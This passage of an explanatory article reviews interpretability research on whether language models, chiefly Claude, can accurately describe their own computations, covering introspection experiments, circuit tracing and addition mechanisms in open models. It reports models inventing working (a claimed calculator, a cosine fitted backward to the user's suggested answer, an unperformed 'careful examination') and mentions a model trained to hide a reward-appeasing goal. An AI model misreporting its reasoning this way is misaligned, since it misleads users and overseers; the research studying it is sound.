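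*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a follow-up with open models from the Qwen3 family, found that a model can learn a skill long before it can report on it accurately. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models given the same training also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate.

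The researchers then removed parts of what the 32-billion-parameter model had learned, layer by layer. The later version depended on layers five or six positions closer to the input than the early version did. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the information in early enough layers for its existing language machinery to use it. A second experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its preferences after ordinary training did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40.

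So Claude's lack of insight into its addition may depend on how it learned to add, and also on where in the network the relevant information sits and whether anything connects that information to the words of an explanation.

### A lie, ignorance or a justification

Claude lied only if it knew its real method and concealed it. Anthropic describes another case that looks more like concealment. Researchers had trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, appeasing the biases of the automatic scorers used in training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it in the activations. Lindsey and colleagues report nothing like this for the sum, and it is hard to see what Claude would gain by hiding an estimate. But they did not trace the reply, where signs of concealment would appear.

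Ignorance is a simpler explanation, but it could mean either that information about the method is unavailable to the model when it writes its reply, or that the information is available but doesn't affect the reply.

The question may also have sounded like a request for a justification. When a teacher asks a pupil "How did you get that?", a good answer shows that the result is correct. Claude's reply does this faultlessly for 95, and as a justification it makes no claim about what happened inside the network. This would excuse Claude to some extent, but a user who wanted to know how the model works would still come away with a false belief.

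The easiest test would be to reword the question. Researchers could ask the model for a proof that 95 is right, and separately for a description of what happened inside the network, with "I don't know" allowed as an answer. If the model describes carrying only when asked for a proof, its original reply was probably a justification. If it describes carrying in both cases, that becomes less likely.

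Another test is to change the model's method and see whether its explanation changes too. Researchers could disrupt the size path while the model works out its answer, then restore the model and ask how it got that answer. If the explanation never changed, that would suggest it doesn't depend on the method. This would be evidence against self-knowledge, but it wouldn't rule out lying, because a lying model could also give the same explanation every time.

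To show that Claude was lying, researchers would need to find a representation of the real method in the model while it replied, and show that the model used it to decide what to conceal. The most convincing evidence would be that suppressing the features involved in concealment led the model to describe its estimate.

Atkinson and colleagues offer a more general test of whether a report and the behaviour it describes share a cause. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to their Qwen model. Both members of a pair made good choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each component of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports. They measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the scores have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08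 for the others.

The two groups overlap, so the test can't show whether an individual report is faithful, and Atkinson and colleagues caution that a low score is not strong evidence that a report is unfaithful. Claude's reply would also be hard to test because the model has to do some arithmetic again to write "6+9=15", probably with some of the same lookup features. The answer and the explanation could therefore share components even if the original calculation didn't influence the explanation.

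### What models notice about their own activations

Whether ignorance is a likely explanation depends on what models can generally tell about their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded how a model's activations differed between two texts, such as one in capital letters and an ordinary one, and added this difference to the activations in another conversation. This "injects" the concept, here something like shouting. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

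Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models falsely reported one. The models sometimes reported an injection before it had affected any words they could have inferred it from. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that added 36 and 59, was also tested, but the two Opus models generally did best.

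Another of these experiments is closer to the question "How did you get that?" Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. A model therefore seems able to consult its earlier activations when it explains an earlier output. This makes an accurate account of a sum possible in principle, but recognising that an output was intended requires much less information than describing how the model computed it.

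*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models noticed injections far more often than they could name the injected concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials with coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%.

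When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Correct guesses came later in the reply than wrong ones. If the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, correct guesses became rarer at many layers, but detection hardly changed. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that they name the right concept mainly because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it.

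Some of the detections are also doubtful. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they had. At one setting where Qwen did better, 29% of the time it still claimed to feel as if it had hands. The researchers found evidence of introspection beyond these false positives, but only at certain layers and injection strengths.

"Carried the 1" may be a default answer, like "apple", that the model gives when it has to supply details it can't access. This is only an analogy, because nobody had injected anything during the addition, so there was nothing unusual for Claude to notice.

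People also give unreliable accounts of their own minds. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection. As they describe it, people have a real ability to notice that something unusual has happened, but make up the explanation afterwards. In experiments on "choice blindness", people can fail to notice that someone has switched the outcome of a choice they made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers could expose the false reports in these experiments only because they had an independent record of the original decision. For Claude, the traced circuit is that record. People are not always wrong about themselves, though. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which the weights people reported correlated at about 0.80 with the weights that guided their choices.

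Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in smaller models. He altered part of the computation in eight open models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. In sham runs, he altered nothing. He scored the models by how reliably their answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the score was 0.5007.

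The information was nevertheless present. In two of the models, a probe detected from the activations whether Ferrara had intervened, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer fell after an intervention. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. This is the second kind of ignorance, in which the information is present but does not affect the reply. Ferrara's interventions and prompts, as well as the sizes of his models, differed from those in the concept injection experiments, so the results don't establish that only large models can introspect.

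There is better evidence that models know something about what they are going to say. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict things such as the fifth word of an answer they had not yet written, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after long reasoning. Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021, so a difference this large would be unlikely if there were no real advantage). The paper takes this as evidence that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that others lack.

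A model that can predict it will answer 95 may still be unable to report whether it carried a 1. Naphade and colleagues distinguish knowledge of outputs from knowledge of internal mechanisms, and leave the second to future work.

### Training models to describe their own workings

If models lack a connection between their computations and their explanations, training might supply one. After Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on examples of correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled also improved, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. Ferrara trained a model to report interventions, and the model then correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, even though the alterations were new to it.

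Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to what an explanation of arithmetic would require. They ran activation patching on factual sentences in the open model Qwen3-8B. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the country whose capital is Paris, and the researchers copy in activations from a sentence about Rome. They then trained the model to predict whether such a change would alter its answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Training raised the share of complete predictions it got right from 5% to 64%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when they trained it to make the same predictions about Qwen.

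The ten-point gap suggests that Qwen has some advantage in explaining itself, but this need not involve anything like introspection. In another experiment, the researchers trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while a much larger Llama model did somewhat worse. Performance seems to depend on how similar the explaining model's activations are to those of the model it explains. Even the "self-explaining" models describe a frozen copy of themselves from before the training.

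Researchers could try the same approach on addition by tracing how the model does many sums, training it to describe the traced methods, and testing it on a different kind of calculation. The model would learn to reproduce the tracing tool's output, including any mistakes, so the training would work only if the traces were accurate. Li and colleagues write that when the stakes are high, people must always check what a model says about itself against more rigorous methods.

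## A square root and a cosine: real and invented working

Claude explained 36 + 59 only after it had answered. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three short chains of thought that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote before its final answers. Each had the digit 8 at the crucial step. The researchers' graphs suggest that the 8 came from actually computing a square root in one case, from a guess in another, and from the user's own answer in the third.

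### Three ways to write an 8

In the easiest problem, the user asked for floor(5 × √0.64), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4, and asked Claude to check this briefly, step by step. Claude correctly wrote that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that the floor of 4 is 4.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the 8 in "0.8". In the graph, features for 64 and for square roots feed features for taking a square root, which feed a feature for "the square root of 64 is 8". That feature promotes the output "8". The model may have memorised this root, as it seems to have memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Even then, the working would be faithful, because Claude wrote only that the root is 0.8 and didn't say how it found it.

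The researchers then asked for floor(5 × cos(23423)), which is much harder without a calculator. When the user suggested no answer, Claude wrote that "using a calculator" the cosine was about −0.8939, though it had no calculator. It multiplied this by 5 to get −4.4695 and rounded down to −5. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so Claude's value has the wrong sign and the right answer is 3.

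The graph for this 8 has features for a zero and for decimals that start with zero, but shows no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

In the third case, the user asked for the same cosine expression but again claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude no longer mentioned a calculator. It wrote that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so five times a cosine lies between −5 and 5. It then put cos(23423) at about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and told the user that this confirmed the answer of 4.

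The graph for this 8 begins with the user's 4. It also has features for 5, which draw on both the 5 in the question and Claude's own earlier phrase about multiplying by 5. Together these lead to features for dividing by 5, then to one for "4/5 → 0.8", and finally to the 8. Claude needed a number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5, and wrote that number down as the cosine:

$$\text{written: } \cos(23423) \approx 0.8,\quad 5 \times 0.8 = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{traced: } 4 \div 5 = 0.8$$

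A reader who checked the invented step with a calculator might well accept it, because 0.755 rounds to 0.8. But 5 × 0.755 is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3, while 5 × 0.8 is exactly 4. (With the calculator set to degrees, the cosine is 0.92 and the user's 4 is right, but Claude's 0.8 is not.)

The graph shows only where the 8 came from. Once "0.8" was in the text, Claude may really have multiplied it by 5 to get the 4 in the next line. If researchers changed the written 0.8 to 0.6 and the final answer changed to 3, they could correctly conclude that the answer depended on the written working. But they could still miss that Claude had derived the 0.8 from the answer it was supposed to be checking.

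Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing each group of features in turn. Suppressing any group weakened the features further along the path. Suppressing "say 8" or "4/5 → 0.8" made Claude less likely to write a number beginning with 8, which is close to what anyone would expect, since those features promote an 8. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5", at the start of the path, also moved the answer away from 0.8. This is better evidence, because the user's 4 should not have mattered to this step if Claude had estimated the cosine from 23,423.

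The researchers also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's working consistently ended at whatever answer the user had given. In the square-root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct final answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

This behaviour is easy to notice when the user's hint is wrong. If the user had suggested 3, the same method would have given a cosine of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 and the correct final answer, which would have hidden the behaviour.

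### A mechanism found and a calculation not found

Both cosine answers contain invented working, but the evidence from tracing is much stronger for the one with a hint. The researchers found where that answer's 0.8 came from, disrupted that path and saw the output change. Their account could be incomplete, but any computation they missed would not undo the finding that the user's 4 influenced the supposed cosine.

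For the calculator answer, Lindsey and colleagues can report only that they saw no calculation, and they acknowledge that Claude may have done something they couldn't see. Anthropic's summary says more strongly that the techniques reveal "no evidence at all" of the claimed calculation. This accurately describes the graph, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that no calculation took place.

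How much the missing calculation should count depends on how often the method would find one that was there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a calculation is as likely as not. Suppose also that tracing reveals a quarter of real calculations and never shows one that didn't happen. If the researchers find nothing, the probability of a calculation is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43$$

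so it has fallen only from 50% to 43%. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about safety audits, where a failure to find anything wrong would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking that a model is safe.

They also give an example of a possible hidden computation. The cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0, and Claude could have used this to choose a plausible digit. A model using this pattern well would choose 9, though, which is the first decimal about 29% of the time, compared with 12% for 8. Using the pattern would still be an informed guess based on cosines in general rather than a calculation of this one.

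Claude had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false whatever else happened in the network. The value it gave was also badly wrong. These facts are stronger evidence than the graph that Claude invented the result. However, Claude may have tried to estimate the cosine and failed, and the graph cannot rule this out.

### What the tracing added

Without access to the model's activations, anyone who can send Claude a prompt could change the user's suggested answer and see that Claude's cosine follows the hint. They could probably also work out the division by 5 from the numbers Claude writes. Earlier studies detected unfaithful reasoning this way, by altering a prompt and checking whether the model mentioned what had changed its answer.

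Lindsey and colleagues did these steps in the opposite order, first tracing the dependence on the hint in a single response and then changing the hint to check their account. This order could help when nobody knows what to change. A long prompt may contain dozens of things that could have swayed the model, and a graph might show which of them a suspicious step used.

However, their experiment doesn't show that tracing can do this. They describe their example as somewhat artificial, and chose the prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. A user's suggested answer is an obvious thing to suspect. They say the experiment doesn't simulate a harder audit in which the researchers have no strong expectations, and they leave open whether their methods can reliably recognise unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use.

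The researchers also can't explain why Claude used the hint at all. They suspect that features related to flattery or to using hints were involved, but these don't appear in the graphs, which don't show why attention picks out one part of a prompt over another. Because they haven't found a motive, their term "motivated reasoning" describes only the direction of the calculation. The difficulty of the problem may also have mattered, since Claude ignored the same hint when it could take the square root itself.

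Other researchers have since used probes, which can test many more responses than tracing by hand. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes could identify reasoning driven by a hint even when it was hard to detect from the written working. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that models trained to follow instructions have often settled on an answer before they write any reasoning. A probe can suggest that the working is a rationalisation without showing how the model produced a particular step, as tracing did for the division by 5.

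### Guesses presented as proofs

Models also make false claims about their working when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such claims in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students. They used 215 problems for which a correct final answer is strong evidence of a correct solution, and kept only the responses with correct answers.

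They were looking for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, which are clearly invalid steps that a model uses to reach its answer and never admits to. Another model split each solution into steps and identified the ones that led to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it was obviously invalid, whether the solution depended on it, and whether the model later took it back. Finally, one of the researchers read every response that Claude had flagged.

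One of the problems asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried one pair of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work. It then declared that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. There is no such examination in its working. As with the calculator, the model claims to have done something more reliable than anything it wrote down.

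Shortcuts were less common in models that "think", which means that they produce a long chain of thought before they respond to the user:

| Model | Correct answers | With a confirmed shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (thinking) | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |

These rates come from very few cases and depend on the judge. When Arcuschin and colleagues used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it flagged 34.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct answers with thinking off and 22.8% with it on, apparently before any human review. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of individual steps. But a solution has many steps and a single shortcut is enough to flag it, so small disagreements can change the rate a lot. Thinking models had lower rates under both judges.

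The models might have memorised the answers and then written poor proofs to fit them. To test this, the researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, on ten problems from the December 2024 competition, which took place after the model's training data ended. The judge flagged 17 shortcuts and a human reviewer confirmed 14, so memorised answers probably don't explain all the shortcuts.

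Alternatively, the models may not recognise the bad steps as bad. Arcuschin and colleagues asked each model to grade its own solutions in a separate conversation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases. They take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also found such a step in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, so its verdict on the 13 is weak evidence that it was aware of the errors when it wrote them.

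An invalid proof can also be a faithful account of bad reasoning. If Claude really did jump from one failed example to a conclusion about every n, its working reports that step accurately, and only the "careful examination" is invented. Arcuschin and colleagues say they measure "behavioural faithfulness", or whether a model's written reasoning is consistent with its answers. They treat this consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation, and they did not trace any circuits.

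They also tested consistency more directly, with 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river is south of a place and whether that place is south of the river. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. They asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the cosine experiments, was unfaithful on 7.4% of the pairs. The highest rate was 13.5%, for GPT-4o-mini, and the lowest was 0.04%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

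Models often kept the same answer by changing the facts they cited, such as a film's release date. This resembles Claude's invented cosine, where the working also seems to have been fitted to an answer. The researchers could not establish that the models were fitting facts to their answers, because rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls. Circuit tracing might distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

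## What other studies find when models add

The evidence against Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 comes from one method, circuit tracing, applied to one model whose parameters are not public. Other researchers have studied addition in open models, mostly without transcoders. Their results can't confirm Claude's graph, because another model may add differently, but they show whether different methods produce similar findings and whether any model carries the 1.

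### Neurons that follow simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied short problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching to find each model's arithmetic circuit, the parts that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced everything outside this circuit in Llama 3 8B with its average activations, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

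The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for different pairs of numbers, similar to the operand plots for Claude. Many neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others were active when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division by a particular number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a store of memorised answers.

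Each rule fits many answers, but several together can single one out, much as a rough size and a last digit do in Claude. To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95% on problems the rule covers, and by less on other problems. The drop on covered problems wasn't larger partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers also removed neurons from all the rules that apply to a given problem, and removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

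These rules closely resemble Claude's features. "The result is between 150 and 180" plays the same role as "sum near 92", and a rule about the remainder after division by 10 plays the same role as "sum ends in 5". Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that, like Claude's input features, respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. They describe an unordered bag of rules where Anthropic describes two paths, but this may mostly reflect how each team groups its findings.

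Both teams rely on patterns that people can recognise, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their procedure matched a neuron to a rule if the two overlapped by more than 60%, so a neuron labelled "even first number" may fail to respond to many even numbers.

### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number as a position on several circles at once, each with a different period. A circle's period is how far you count before returning to the same position. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 86 share a position because they have the same last digit.

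The researchers describe a number $a$ by its size and by a pair of coordinates for each period $T$:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, so they call this representation a generalised helix. They propose that the models add by rotation, a method known as the Clock algorithm. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, the hour hand turns three steps further and points to 1. For 36 + 59, the rotations would be:

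| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The smaller circles are useful because neighbouring numbers on the circle with period 100 are only 3.6° apart. An error of 11° there would turn 95 into 92 or 98. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so the same error would not change the last digit. A slightly noisy model would therefore get a rough total from the largest circle and an exact last digit from the smaller ones, which is very close to what Anthropic found in Claude. The model doesn't need to carry, because the angle on the largest circle reflects both numbers in full.

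Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted activations for the right one. The real activations raised the model's score for the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Activations calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, and those from a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the angles.

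The evidence for the rotation is weaker. The researchers identified layers where the positions of the two numbers go in and the position of the sum comes out, but they couldn't isolate the calculation in between. They suspect that the models use trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and they say that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together.

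### An addition module in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, examined the calculation more directly. The team asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could have moved six steps around it.

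The researchers showed this by copying the relevant activations between different kinds of question. When they copied them from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied them from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never a month. This worked even when the model had got the month question wrong. For example, when asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model had often reached the correct sum, 30, but failed to turn it into a month.

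Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the matching period.

For two of these neurons, "heuristic" and "circle" describe the same mechanism. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Nikankin and colleagues would classify them as parity heuristics. On the circle account, they set the angle on the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two neurons, the model's output spread from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if parity helps to separate 95 from 94 and 96.

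The periods also fit the earlier search by Arora and colleagues, who found no Llama neurons that track remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9.

Llama's neurons also have a property that matters for the lookup step in Claude's graph. Each one calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, after passing one through a smooth threshold. Ignoring the threshold, a neuron that computes

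$$(5.5 - a - b)\,(a + b - 4.5)$$

is positive when $a + b$ is 5 and negative when it is 4 or 6. The parallelogram constraint rules this out for a feature that only adds up its inputs. A model with such neurons can therefore recognise a sum without first looking up pairs of digits. If Claude has them too, some of its lookup features may come from the design of the transcoder rather than from the model.

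The trigonometric formula also requires multiplication. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one number in the first weighted sum and the other in the second. In ordinary addition, though, every neuron mixes both numbers in both sums, so the neurons match the formula less closely.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to steer the model towards a chosen sum. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for general readers, says in a note that this makes the story "compelling, but incomplete". The study also covers only one model. Whether researchers find a shared mechanism may depend on how they look for one. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each task and found that these circuits shared few neurons.

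### The same circles with a different operation

Finding that a model places numbers on circles isn't enough to tell how it adds them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* by training small networks to add modulo 59, where the count starts again from 0 after 58. Both main network designs learned to place numbers on circles. One appeared to add angles, as in the Clock algorithm. The other appeared to use what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle, and works out which slice contains that point.

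On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both lead to 4 o'clock, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The direction of the midpoint therefore gives the sum, although some pairs with the same sum, such as 6 and 10, have a midpoint in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. The method fails for numbers that face each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because these pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, the centre of the clock.

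This weakness can be used to tell the two algorithms apart. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm should give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, while the distance between them should not affect the score in a network that uses the Clock algorithm. In the network without learned attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The network can still add accurately because it combines several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another.

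Later work disputes that the two designs learned different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined two of the original ones. In both designs, the first layer arranged the pairs of numbers in the same disc, and neurons were most active when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly describes both kinds of network as using versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, despite differences in detail.

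So the 2023 result is no longer strong evidence that these networks compute differently. It still shows that two different operations on the same circles can give the same answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments established which representation GPT-J uses, but a model could use that representation without performing the exact rotation in the Clock algorithm.

### Separate digits and missing carries

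Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, present evidence for a method closer to a schoolchild's column-by-column addition than either the heuristics or the circles are. They looked for neurons whose activations depend strongly on the two digits in one column, and grouped them into circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds.

They then copied the activations of one circuit from one sum into another. In their example, the model calculates 347 + 231 = 578. When the researchers patch in the ones circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer becomes 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of trials for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

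Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons are partly fragments of these circuits. In a small check, they found a neuron for even results in the ones circuit and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. The circuits are much larger than those in the other studies, however. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, compared with 1.5% for Nikankin and colleagues and 0.2% in Goodfire's module. These figures don't directly contradict each other, because many neurons can respond to a digit while few are necessary for the answer. But patching such a large share of a layer shows only roughly where the model does the arithmetic.

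Baeumel and colleagues describe a circuit that handles the tens column on its own. This conflicts with Claude's graph, in which the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole total. Their main experiments can't show which account is right for Llama, because they used only sums without carries. In such sums, adding the tens column gives the same digit as a precise enough estimate of the total.

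A further experiment did include carries. The researchers again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but took the ones circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The answer should become 582 if that circuit also passes on a carry, or 572 if it supplies only the last digit. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. The researchers conclude that Llama probably handles carries in a separate mechanism, which they didn't find.

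This is what we would expect from Claude's graph, since its last-digit path produces a 5 but no carry. It is also close to a direct test of the claim "I carried the 1", though in a different model.

### A model that does pass on a carry

The same experiment gives the opposite result in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann took the tens circuit from sums like 347 + 482 = 829, where 4 + 8 produces a carry, and patched it into sums like 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. In Llama 3 8B, the same kind of patch had mostly produced answers like 528, with the 5 unchanged.

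The 6 is good evidence of a carry because neither 578 nor 829 starts with 6. Gemma seems to have combined the 3 and 2 in the hundreds column with a carry from the patched tens. If it said it had carried a 1 into the hundreds, that part of its explanation would be true.

Llama writes 578 as a single token, while Gemma writes it one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds. Gemma must therefore compute whether the tens will produce a carry before it writes them. Baeumel and colleagues argue that models look ahead only one digit to do this. In 147 + 293, that is enough, because the tens add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the ones are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the ones, and a model that looks only one digit ahead can't reliably predict it.

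Models make most of their mistakes on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, but they do better than guessing. The researchers tested one set of these sums in which the ones digits produce a carry, such as 246 + 155, and another in which they don't, such as 256 + 142. A model that doesn't use the ones digits can't distinguish the two sets, so it should average about 50% across them. Gemma 2 9B got 94% of the first set right and 80% of the second, and Mistral 7B got 77% and 71%. Both models must therefore have used some information from the ones digits.

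The overall figures also don't fit a strict limit of one-digit lookahead. Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8% without an example in the prompt and 99.2% with one. With random digits, one-digit lookahead should limit accuracy on the first digit to about 95%, because 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, the only ambiguous column total. Baeumel and colleagues calculate a limit of 97.4%, but they treat all 19 possible totals as equally likely.

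### Carries as a matter of degree

A more gradual account would explain why models struggle with these sums without failing completely. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates how much the columns to the right contribute and then rounds this down to a whole carry. They call the unrounded quantity the carry potential:

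$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the total of the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total of the one after that, and so on. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, the potential is 15/10 = 1.5, which gives a carry of 1, and a small error would not change that. For the first digit of 246 + 155, the potential is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, and for 256 + 142 it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. The first of these sums needs a carry of 1 and the second a carry of 0, although their potentials differ by only 0.03.

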